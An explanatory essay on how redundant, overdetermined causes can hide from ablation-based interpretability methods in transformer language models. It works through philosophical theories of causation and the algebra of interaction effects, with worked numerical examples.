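# Simultaneous overdetermination in large language models

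## What overdetermination means and why it could hide causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough without the others. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. The rocks hit at the same instant, each hard enough to break the glass, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown.

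The puzzle is that neither throw made a difference. Most people think of a cause as something whose absence would have changed the outcome. David Lewis's 1973 theory, the best known of its kind according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), starts from the same idea, and lawyers use it as the but-for test. As Halpern (2015) puts it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, the test is that B would not have occurred but for A. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, and the same is true of Billy's. By this test, neither throw caused the breakage, which is hard to accept because the bottle would not have broken if neither had thrown.

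Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory of causation because they prompt no clear judgement, and later formal theories handle them in different ways. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot ignore them as easily, because they want to identify all the parts of a model that produce a given answer. They switch off a part, run the model again and look for a change. If either of two parts is enough to produce the answer without the other, as either rock was enough to break the bottle, switching off one changes nothing and the procedure misses both.

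Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that methods of this kind systematically miss redundant causes, but conceded that nobody had yet shown a case like the two rocks in a large language model. How serious the problem is depends on how the model works internally and how exactly researchers intervene on it.

### Components, ablations and circuits

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vectors and adds its output to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) analyzed GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information between positions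 in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. A final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

The comparison with the rocks applies because every part of the model adds its output to a shared stream, so two attention heads can promote the same word at the same time.

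A component here is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a second network is trained to pick out). A task from Wang and colleagues illustrates the effects at issue. GPT-2 small has to finish sentences of a single type, such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop, John hands a drink to somebody, and the missing last word is "Mary". The natural measure of success is the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative, here "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model had an average margin of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

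To ablate a component is to replace its activation, the numbers it outputs for a given input, with zero, an average, or its activation on another input (resampling). Wang and colleagues used averages, reasoning that zero is arbitrary and that later parts of the model may depend on the component's usual activation. The choice of replacement can determine the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

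Activation patching is more targeted because the replacement comes from a second input that the researcher chooses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched component processes information about the landmark. Researchers can patch in two directions. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it.

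Researchers hope to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the whole model, by ablating everything outside it. A complete circuit must also contain every component that matters, including any that begin to matter only after others are removed. Recall, a term from information retrieval, is the share of the true causes that a search finds.

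A circuit can be faithful and still badly incomplete. For example, a "circuit" for the broken bottle might contain only Suzy's throw. If we replay the scene with nothing else, the bottle breaks every time, so the explanation is perfectly faithful even though it omits the other throw.

### Four ways for two causes to share an effect

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both push the model toward the right answer. In the simplest case their effects add, so each contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. If A adds 2 to the margin and B adds 1, removing A lowers the margin by 2 and removing B lowers it by 1. A researcher who ablates them one at a time therefore finds both and measures their effects correctly.

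The forest fire in *Causes and Explanations* (2013) is an example of simultaneous overdetermination. Two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn down the whole forest. Both fires burn, and neither is a backup that starts only if the other goes out.

Preemption is similar, except that only one of the potential causes produces the effect. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. The first assassin's shot kills the dictator, but the second would have killed him if she hadn't fired. In Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy throws a split second earlier, so the bottle has already shattered when Billy's rock arrives. Language models have something similar in the backup heads described by Wang and colleagues, which copy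 the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are disabled.

Finally, an effect may need both causes. In a second version of the fire in *Causes and Explanations*, a single match would die down, and only two together burn the forest. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the mixture of the two words, so removing either word removes the answer. Real circuits can work this way. In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), removing one identified part of a circuit cut the capability to a median of 5% of its original level, while removing a random head from outside the circuit left it at 99% to 102%.

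| Pattern | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Active in the intact run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive causes | Effect falls by A's share | Effect falls by B's share | Effect falls by the sum | A and B |
| Simultaneous overdetermination | Little or no change | Little or no change | Effect disappears | A and B |
| Preemption | Little or no change if B takes over fully | No change | Effect disappears | A only |
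| Jointly needed causes | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | A and B |

Overdetermination and preemption with a perfect backup produce the same outputs in all three removals. To tell them apart, one has to look inside the model and check whether B was already active before anyone intervened on A. Philosophers call both redundant causation. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) follows Lewis in calling preemption the asymmetric kind and overdetermination the symmetric kind, in which the causes are on a par. In discussions of neural networks, people often use "redundancy" loosely for both, and frequently for spare capacity as well.

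A and B need not be single components. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), overdetermination in the literature commonly means that two or more distinct *sets* of causes are each sufficient. This definition suits networks better, and it allows one causal pattern to occur inside another. Suppose five heads can produce an answer only together, and another five can do the same. Every head is necessary within its group, but ablating any one of the ten leaves the answer unchanged because the other group can still produce it.

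Whether a component looks redundant also depends on how finely we describe the effect. Suppose two heads each contribute 2 to a margin of 4 in favor of "Mary". Removing one halves the margin, but the model still answers "Mary", so the head looks redundant if we record only the answer and additive if we record the margin. The philosopher Martin Bunzl made much the same point about the rocks in 1979. He argued that each rock affects how the glass breaks, so under a full enough description each was necessary for that exact breakage, and overdetermination is impossible. Schaffer replies that by this standard a hound baying in the distance helps to cause a murder, because its noise slightly changes how the murder happens. Similarly, almost any ablation in a network will change a logit slightly, so researchers have to decide how small a change to treat as no change.

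### Mueller's argument

Mueller begins with what interpretability researchers mean when they call a method causal. In practice they mean that it intervenes: it changes an activation and measures what happens to the output. Such methods take over the counterfactual theory of causation with its weak spots included, and redundant causes are one of them. (The other that he discusses, that dependence of C on B and of B on A does not guarantee dependence of C on A, is a separate problem.)

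He grants that causes as neatly simultaneous as the two rocks are rare in ordinary life, but thinks networks are different because so much in them happens in parallel. The output of an MLP layer with *n* neurons is in effect *n* simultaneous causes, and at least some of these probably have similar effects later in the network. He also points out that engineers can prune networks, or distil them into smaller ones, without losing much performance. Pruning is weak evidence for this particular claim, because it shows only that a network could do without certain parts. Overdetermination also requires that the removed parts could have produced the effect on their own, and an idle component could not have done so even though it can be pruned.

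Mueller's central example has two neurons, A1 and A2, that both excite a third component, B. Either neuron alone raises B close to the level at which the model shows the behaviour. Activating both raises B only slightly more, because its response has levelled off. A researcher who ablates each neuron separately sees only a small dip each time, and may conclude that neither contributes. The two neurons can have different functions. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts the names of countries. They would be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, and only more varied text would distinguish them.

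In his view, preemption is easier to deal with because simple ablation reveals the active cause, and ablating that cause then reveals the backup. The first step works only if the backup is imperfect, since a perfect one would hide the active cause too. Backups usually seem to be imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, which still left a fairly large effect of about 0.3. Simple ablation reveals none of the causes when they are simultaneous, so the search has no place to start.

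One would then have to search over sets of components, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and finer units would make even more. Mueller accepts that testing every combination is infeasible. He proposes greedy searches, more varied data, and interventions that switch a component on where it is normally inactive as well as off where it is normally active.

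Mueller argues that the causes a search misses may not be random, which matters even if the search finds most of the important ones. Some kinds of phenomena may be more likely than others to have redundant encodings. Single ablations would then hide those kinds in particular and give a skewed picture of how models work. This is a conjecture, but it is the right thing to worry about, because a biased sample of causes is more misleading than one that is only incomplete.

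He also considers the objection that all this depends on treating causes as on or off, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. He partly agrees, because degrees make partial causes easier to handle. But if several variables all push an output towards similar values, changing one at a time will still recover them poorly. And people who build circuits usually keep only the components above a threshold, which turns a graded measurement back into a yes or no.

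Near the end, Mueller acknowledges as a limitation that simultaneous overdetermination "has not yet been attested in large language models". There were examples of preemption and evidence that redundancy is common, but he could not find a group of components that has the same effect on an output whether some or all of its members are active. He says that when several causes in a network favour the same effect, they generally add up, so each makes a measurable contribution that a search can find.

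This is slightly at odds with the earlier part of his paper, where he expects ablation methods to have "significantly lower recall than expected", because single ablations mostly work if parallel causes mostly add. He gives no measurement for either generalisation. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often contributions level off in trained models, which is an empirical question.

### Can such groups exist, do they, and what do they cost?

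It helps to keep these questions apart, because an answer to one of them can easily pass for an answer to another.

There is little doubt that such groups can exist, since any component whose response levels off makes them possible. To demonstrate this, Mueller cites Heimersheim and Nanda, who describe an OR gate in which component C is active if A or B is. But their gate is a hypothetical three-part circuit, and the parallel components they name in real transformers are backup heads, which are a case of preemption.

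Overdetermination does not require a coincidence. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that two rocks could strike a window together only through a conspiracy or a cosmic accident. Schaffer answers with the example of one large rock whose eastern and western halves would each have broken the window. The halves arrive together because they are parts of the same rock. Training on the same data could plausibly link a model's components in a similar way. But the example also suggests that one can create overdetermination just by dividing a strong cause in two. A strong attention head might count as one cause or as several redundant ones, depending on whether the researcher studies whole heads or smaller parts of them. Researchers who claim to have found a case of overdetermination therefore have to specify what they count as a component.

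Whether such groups exist in trained language models is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any one of its MLPs after the first, but could no longer do it when they knocked out all eleven. Overdetermination would produce this result, but so would eleven MLPs that each add a modest share, if losing one share is too little to change the answer. Later layers may also have compensated for the loss of earlier ones.

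*The Kinetics of Training* leaves a similar choice between explanations open. Shortly after a capability appears in training, ablating single heads identifies the ones responsible. By the final checkpoint, in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, no single head stood out in the test for copying. The paper attributes this to circuits spreading into redundant copies. That may be right, but each head's signal would also weaken if many heads made small contributions that simply added up. To separate the explanations, one has to show that each group of heads suffices without the others and that all the groups were active before the intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* asks directly whether disjoint parts of a set of neurons can each do the job.

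Even after someone found a convincing case, it would still be unclear how much overdetermination reduces recall, the share of true causes that a method finds. Suppose a behaviour has 40 causes and two of them form a redundant pair. Single ablations can find the other 38, a recall of 95%. If 20 of the 40 belong to such groups, recall drops to 50%. One confirmed pair could occur in either situation. Calculating recall also requires the true number of causes, which nobody knows in advance for a trained model. Mueller suggests starting with toy models that have overdetermination and preemption built in, where the builder knows every cause and can count how many a method finds.

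## What theories of causation say when either cause would do

Even someone who built a toy model and knows every connection in it has to decide what counts as a cause before counting the causes. Theories of causation disagree about the two rocks. On some theories neither throw caused the breakage, on others each did, and on at least one only the pair did. The choice matters in practice because each theory requires a different experiment on a network.

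### Lewis on dependence and influence

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) says that one event depends causally on another when the pair passes the but-for test. He treats dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary. One event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before.

The chain of dependence is meant to handle preemption. Suppose the second assassin lowered his rifle because he saw the first one fire. If her bullet had then vanished in mid-air, the dictator would have lived. His death therefore depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on her pulling the trigger, so her shot caused his death even though the second assassin would have killed him without it.

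No such chain exists for the rocks, because if Suzy's rock had vanished just before it hit, Billy's would still have broken the bottle. By Lewis's definition, neither throw is a cause, although the two together are if we treat them as a single event. Lewis had set symmetrical cases aside, so he did not defend this result.

Ordinary single ablation tests for dependence. The chain suggests a more careful experiment, in which a researcher blocks only the signal that component A sends to the output and lets every other component read A as usual. A backup that activates only when A fails will then stay inactive, and the answer will disappear. If component B was already strong enough to produce the answer, the answer will remain.

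In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) broadened his earlier question of whether an effect occurs to include when and how it occurs. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a close substitute for it, that differs slightly in time or manner. C influences E if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of C would have led to alterations of E that are not all the same. C causes E if a chain of such influence runs from C to E.

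In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers trained to obey the higher rank. The soldiers would have advanced on either order alone. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference. The major's order therefore caused the advance.

If a heavier rock or a different aim would have changed how the glass broke, each throw influenced the shattering, and Lewis would call the throws joint causes. But if the effect is an alarm that either rock sets off and that always sounds the same, small changes to one throw would make no difference to the alarm, so neither throw influences it.

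Testing for influence in a network means varying a component's activation over a range and recording the whole output. This can reveal components that ablation misses. Suppose a neuron fires whenever its total input is at least 1, and heads A and B each supply 1. Setting A to 0 leaves a total of 1, so the neuron still fires. Setting A to −1 brings the total to 0, so the neuron stops firing. It is a judgement whether −1 is "not too distant" from A's original value of 1, and it would help to know whether A ever takes such values on real text.

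Lewis also noted that supposing a throw did not occur is ambiguous. We could suppose that the throw was deleted or that a variant replaced it. The smallest departure from what happened would be an almost identical throw, which would have almost identical effects. The same ambiguity arises when researchers ablate a model's components. Zero ablation is closer to deletion, and patching in an activation from a similar input is closer to replacement. These methods test different counterfactuals, which is one reason they can give conflicting results.

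The drawback of defining causation as influence is that almost everything has some influence, as with Schaffer's baying hound. Lewis replies that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust.

### Mackie's conditions and the NESS test

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, analyzed causes in terms of sufficient conditions. In his example, investigators blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, because a fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a working sprinkler. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient. More precisely, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and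 sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

Let P be the breakage, A Suzy's throw, X the background it needs (an intact bottle and a clear path), and Y Billy's throw with its own background. Suzy's throw is then an INUS condition of the breakage, and so is Billy's. But Mackie thought that people who say "A caused P" often also imply that A and X were present and that every other sufficient condition was absent unless it included A. Since both throws were present, on this reading neither Suzy's throw nor Billy's caused the breakage. The two throws together don't count as the cause either, because Mackie's sufficient conditions contain nothing superfluous, and either throw is superfluous given the other. He did allow for special cases in which a cause is redundant.

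To apply the stricter reading to a network, a researcher would have to identify each group of components that suffices for the answer and check which groups were active in the intact run. A cause would have to belong to every active group. In Mackie's example of such a cause, a cricketer who is a good batsman and also keeps wicket is injured. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune would have lost the match, but the injury led to both, so the team lost because of it. An early attention head that feeds two interchangeable later heads plays the same role as the injury. Ablating the early head removes the answer, but ablating either later head alone does not, so testing one component at a time identifies only the early head as a cause.

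The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright set out in 1985, does not require other sufficient causes to be absent. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Suzy's throw, the intact bottle and the clear path form a set that is sufficient without Billy's throw but not without hers. The same is true of Billy's throw, so each throw is a cause. The two throws together do not count as a single cause, because any sufficient set that contains both would still be sufficient without one of them.

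In a network, one would keep A and its background, ablate the rival components, and check that the answer survives, then ablate A too and check that the answer disappears. A preempted backup could also pass this test, since it switches on when its rival is inactive. Lewis raised the same difficulty in 1973 against a similar definition, in which a cause is any member of a minimal set of actual conditions sufficient for the effect. The preempted assassin seems to belong to such a set too. Strevens (2007) disagrees, arguing in *Mackie Remixed* that Mackie's account handles preemption best.

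### Why the modified Halpern-Pearl definition picks out the pair

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation within a causal model, which consists of variables and equations relating them. Let S be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she doesn't, let B be the same for Billy, and let E be 1 if the bottle breaks. The only equation needed is E = S or B.

In their original definition, S is a cause of E if both occurred and E depends on S under some setting of the other variables, not necessarily the actual one. Switching S back on must also restore E, even if we return variables on the path between them to their actual values, and the cause must contain no superfluous part. If we set B to 0, the equation reduces to E = S, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is a cause for the same reason, but the two throws together are not, because one of them is superfluous. The matching experiment in a language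 model is to ablate B and then test A with B still off.

Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is stricter about the other variables, which one may freeze only at the values they actually had. A set of events X is a cause of E if it meets three conditions:

1. The events in X and the effect E all occurred.
2. With some set of other variables (possibly none) frozen at their actual values, changing X would have prevented E.
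3. No smaller set contained in X meets the second condition.

Suzy's throw alone fails the second condition. If S changes to 0, B is still 1, so E remains 1, and freezing B at its actual value of 1 does not change this. Billy's throw fails for the same reason. If both S and B change to 0, E becomes 0, so the pair meets the second condition. It also meets the third, because neither throw meets the second condition alone. The pair is therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each throw a part of a cause.

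For a network, this means looking for the smallest set of components whose joint ablation removes the answer. Freezing other components also lets us distinguish overdetermination from preemption. The second assassin did not actually fire, so we can freeze that fact. If we then remove the first shot, the dictator lives, so the first shot is a cause on its own.

Similarly, a researcher can save B's activation from the intact run, then ablate A while holding B at the saved value. The researcher also has to freeze any other component that might react to the loss of A. If B was only a backup, it cannot respond to that loss, and the answer disappears. If the model still gives the answer, but stops giving it when both A and B are ablated, B's original activity was already enough.

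### Degrees of responsibility

It seems odd to give one of ten sufficient causes the same standing as a sole cause. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility to reflect the difference. A component that counts as a cause under the original definition has degree 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on that component. Any other component has degree 0.

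A sole cause has *k* = 0 and a responsibility of 1. If two heads, A and B, are each sufficient, the answer depends on A only once B is off, and vice versa, so *k* = 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. With ten sufficient heads, nine must be off before the answer depends on the remaining one, so each has a responsibility of 1/10.

The number of heads does not alone determine the degree of responsibility, however. In the earlier case, ten heads form two groups of five, where each group needs all its members and either group is enough. Disabling one head in the second group breaks that group, and the answer then depends on every head in the first. So *k* = 1, and each of the ten heads has a responsibility of 1/2. Under the modified definition there are 25 causes, each a pair with one head from each group. The other 20 of the 45 possible pairs lie within a single group, and ablating them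 leaves the other group intact.

Ablating any single head leaves the answer intact in both ten-head cases, but destroying the answer takes ten removals in one case and only two in the other. The degree of responsibility indicates how many components a researcher has to change together before a given one matters. It does not measure the component's share of the effect, because shares would add up to 1, and the ten heads with a responsibility of 1/2 each add up to 5.

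A degree of responsibility below 1 does not show that any component is sufficient alone, either. Suppose eleven heads each add 1 to the margin, and the model answers correctly as long as six remain. Five other heads must be removed before the answer depends on any given head, so each has a responsibility of 1/6, although none could produce the answer alone.

### Andreas and Günther's test of production

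In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) remove information about what happened until the model no longer determines whether the effect occurred, then check whether adding the cause brings it about. This test does not require imagining that the cause was absent. Their preliminary definition requires that the cause and the effect both occurred, and that some partial description of the actual events leaves the effect open but guarantees it once the cause is set to occur. The guarantee must hold whichever actual events one also fixes by intervention, so that the cause cannot work through events that never happened.

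If we forget both throws and the breakage, four possibilities fit the equation: nobody threw, only Suzy did, only Billy did, or both did. The bottle stays intact in the first and breaks in the other three, so the outcome is open. Once we set Suzy's throw to occur, the bottle breaks whatever Billy does. We have to leave Billy's throw out of the description because including it would already settle the outcome. Each throw is a cause by this test. Andreas and Günther reach the same result for two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. They later add a condition of weak difference-making for other cases.

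The closest network experiment is to denoise A, which means restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run. Every component in a corrupted run has a definite activation, whereas the definition uses a partial description, which leaves some activations open and requires the effect to follow whatever values they take. A researcher would therefore have to repeat the test with many different values for the open activations, holding fixed only the background that A needs, and check whether A restores the answer each time.

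| Account | Is each rock a cause? | Are both together a cause? | Experiment on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, dependence | No | Yes, as one event | Ablate A, or block only its signal to the output |
| Lewis, influence | Only if altering it changes how the bottle breaks | Yes, as a combination | Vary A's activation over a range |
| Mackie, strict reading | No, though each is an INUS condition | No | Find every active group that suffices and look for shared members |
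| NESS | Yes | No, one is superfluous | Keep A and its background, remove rivals, then remove A |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Yes | No, one is superfluous | Ablate B, then test A |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Only as part of a cause | Yes | Find the smallest set whose ablation removes the answer, freezing others if needed |
| Andreas and Günther | Yes | Defined for single events | Supply A in many altered runs |

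### Are counterfactual theories enough for networks?

Mueller thinks counterfactuals are suitable for studying neural networks, provided that researchers interpret them correctly and intervene on combinations of components as well as single ones. In his view, regularity theories, one alternative, treat correlation as causation. Another theory identifies causation with the transfer of a conserved quantity, but it is unclear what a transformer conserves. He also notes that many alternatives arose because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in settings such as clinical trials, whereas anyone with full access to a network can easily produce them.

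He acknowledges that Andreas and Günther's work deals with overdetermination directly, but doubts that it could yield evidence separating causes from strong correlations. This objection is weak against their 2022 definition, which relies on setting the cause by intervention, something researchers can do in a network. The harder part of applying the definition is running a network on partial information.

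The modified Halpern-Pearl definition supports Mueller's main claim, since it identifies the two rocks as a joint cause by applying a counterfactual test to them as a set. It also shows that testing sets is not enough. The set has to be minimal, because ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would destroy almost any behaviour without explaining it. The researcher also has to freeze the possible backups to distinguish overdetermination from preemption with a joint ablation. With those additions the theory is adequate in principle, although searching the sets may still require too much computation.

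In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) defends the use of interventions to show that a model relies on internal representations, and treats overdetermination as a complication that researchers can handle. If a grease fire and a lightning strike both set fire to a house, we can't go back in time to prevent each in turn. Yetman argues that if we could, and the house burned both times, we would learn that its burning was overdetermined. With a language model, we can run this test by rerunning the same input and removing one candidate cause at a time.

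That inference works for the house only because we already know that both fires were burning and that each could have destroyed it. In a network, two components that do nothing would give the same result if a third produced the answer. We also have to remove both components together, and then rule out a backup by freezing. Yetman's reruns use the right method but don't complete these steps.

Yetman also appeals to control conditions, which the philosopher Jacqueline Harding developed for a different problem. One activation can carry information about two properties, so an intervention aimed at one may disturb the other. Harding checks for this with probes, small networks trained to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe for the second property still works after the intervention, the intervention was narrow enough. This guards against assigning a component the wrong role, but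 it does not reveal a second component with the same role. Probes trained elsewhere in the model could find surviving copies of the information, but they would not show whether the model uses them.

Yetman's last argument is that every science that relies on interventions has to deal with overlapping and redundant causes. Neuroscientists, for example, debate how to interpret the effects of magnetic stimulation on the brain. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon interventions altogether. It also protects positive results, because redundant causes elsewhere do not undo the finding that ablating a component reliably damages a behaviour. But Mueller is concerned with ablations that show no effect, and we cannot tell how many of those components were causes from the fact that neuroscientists face the same difficulty.

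## Why additive contributions are found and redundant ones missed

When ablating a component changes nothing, the component may have had no effect, or it may have been one of two causes that were each sufficient for the behavior. Whether removing one cause alone changes the behavior depends on how that cause combines with the others, and simple algebra describes this dependence exactly.

### The effect of removing a set

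Choose something to measure, such as the margin. Let m(∅) be its value in the intact model and m(S) its value after a researcher ablates every component in a set S. The effect of removing S is the drop from one to the other:

Δ(S) = m(∅) − m(S)

For two components A and B, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave unexplained:

I(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions for attention heads but tracks all the logits instead of one number.

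Suppose the measure is 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. When either component is enough, removing one doesn't change the measure and removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. When both are necessary, removing either one lowers the measure by 1, and so does removing both, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. When the contributions add, the interaction is 0.

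The difference Δ(A, B) − Δ(B) is the effect of removing A from a model that has already lost B, so the interaction is how much removing B increases A's effect. Redundancy makes this interaction positive, but many papers compute it from the causes present instead of those removed, which reverses the sign for a pair. According to *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), researchers in explainable AI usually read a positive score as synergy (causes that work only together) and a negative one as redundancy.

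Pairwise interactions cannot capture what happens only when three components fail together. For that we need a third-order term:

I(A, B, C) = Δ(A, B, C) − Δ(A, B) − Δ(A, C) − Δ(B, C) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C)

The pattern extends to a set T of any size. Take the effect of every subset R of T, give it a plus sign if T has an even number of components more than R and a minus sign if it has an odd number more, and add them up:

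I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Δ(R)

Mathematicians call this a Möbius transform, and Gong and colleagues credit it to Gian-Carlo Rota (1964). It is reversible, so the effect of removing any set of components can be recovered by summing the terms I(T) for all its non-empty subsets. The term for a single component is that component's own effect. This holds for any network, because the formula only rewrites the measured effects as a sum. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for activation patching: the effect of patching a set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more components.

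Single ablations measure only the terms for single components. If ten heads are each sufficient for an answer, the model still gives it after any nine are removed, so the term for all ten heads is 1 and the other 1,022 terms are zero. Testing all the pairs or triples would not help either.

The sign of an interaction is also less informative beyond pairs. If an answer needs three components together, each single effect is 1, each pairwise interaction is −1, and the third-order term is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. Three components that are each sufficient also have a third-order term of 1, so only the lower-order terms distinguish the two cases. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves a related result using three on-off causes whose outcome depends on whether an odd number of them is on. It shows that no single number can encode how much of their predictive value is unique, how much is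 redundant and how much is synergistic.

### Why single removals are enough when causes add

Suppose the margin is a constant plus a share from each component, b + w₁ + … + wₙ, and ablating a component deletes only its share. Then removing component *i* lowers the margin by exactly wᵢ, whatever else has been removed, so every interaction is zero. In a model with 144 heads, a researcher could predict the result of removing any of the 2¹⁴⁴ combinations of heads from just 144 single ablations.

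This is why Mueller regards additive causes as discoverable, and trained models sometimes come close to pure addition. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy, found that for one of three kinds, removing ten attention heads together had 0.963 times the total effect of removing each alone. For a group of six heads, the ratio was only 0.17 to 0.24. A ratio below 1 means a negative interaction, whereas overdetermination would push the ratio above 1.

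### What happens when the response levels off

Mueller's example of two neurons that both excite a component B shows how single removals fail. Let s be the number of these neurons that are active, and suppose B = σ(8s − 4). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

With both neurons active, B is σ(12), or almost exactly 1. With one active it is σ(4), or 0.982, and with neither it is σ(−4), or 0.018. Removing one neuron therefore lowers B by about 0.018, while removing both lowers it by about 0.98. The two single effects add up to 0.036, less than 4% of the effect of removing both. If B were instead proportional to the number of active neurons, with B = 0.5s, each single removal would lower it by 0.5, and the two effects would add up to the full drop of 1 from removing both.

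The −4 in the formula represents the input that B receives from the rest of the model. Changing only this number changes how the same two neurons combine:

| Response of B | Both active | One active | Neither active | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| σ(8s − 4) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 | +0.946 |
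| σ(8s − 8) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0 |
| σ(8s − 12) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.964 | 0.982 | −0.946 |

With −8, the neurons are exactly additive even though the curve is steep, because the two steps are the same size. With −12, B needs both neurons, and their individual effects add up to 1.93 although the total possible loss is only 0.98. A single ablation can therefore understate or overstate a component's role, which is why *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests every subset of its neuron groups.

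The input from the rest of the model varies with the text, so two neurons could be redundant on one sentence and jointly necessary on another. If we average over one sentence of each kind, using the −4 and −12 rows, removing one neuron has an effect of 0.491 and removing both has an effect of 0.982. The neurons look perfectly additive, although their effects do not add on either sentence. Averaging over many prompts is common in this field, and it can hide overdetermination completely. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) makes a similar point about causal systems in general, giving examples where the division into redundant and synergistic effects depends on the system's context or parameters.

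### Does it help that networks are continuous?

Recording the answer instead of the margin changes the measured interaction and can make additive heads look redundant. Suppose that A and B each contribute 3 to the margin and the rest of the model contributes −2, for a total of 4. Removing either one leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right. Removing both leaves −2, and the answer changes. The answer is overdetermined because either one is enough to produce it. But their contributions to the margin are additive, since removing either one lowers it by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6.

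If only two answers are possible, the probability of the right one is σ(4) = 0.98 in the intact model, 0.73 after one removal and 0.12 after both. The interaction for probability is therefore about 0.36, compared with 1 for the answer and 0 for the margin. All three values are correct, so anyone claiming overdetermination has to specify whether the effect is the answer, its probability or the margin.

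In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between answer and margin in models that process images as well as text. They showed the models a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, then studied the cases in which the model correctly said red. In Qwen-VL 7B, they identified 21 attention heads that promote the remembered colour. In 85.5% of the cases where zeroing all 21 changed the answer, zeroing any one of them did not. Yet zeroing a single head still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so a study that recorded only the answers would have missed most of what these heads do.

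However, Lietzow and colleagues found that each of these heads was insufficient alone, so the heads do not overdetermine the answer. They are more like the eleven heads in the earlier example, where any six were enough to decide the vote. The pattern also varies between models. In PaliGemma 3B, single ablations left the answer unchanged in only 35.3% of such cases, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

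A single ablation is sure to recover a component's full contribution only if the response is linear, and a continuous response can be nonlinear. The margin example supports the objection Mueller considered, that effects in a network come in degrees, because the graded measurement recovers both causes at full strength. But the logistic curve is also continuous, and with it a single ablation misses nearly all of either cause's contribution.

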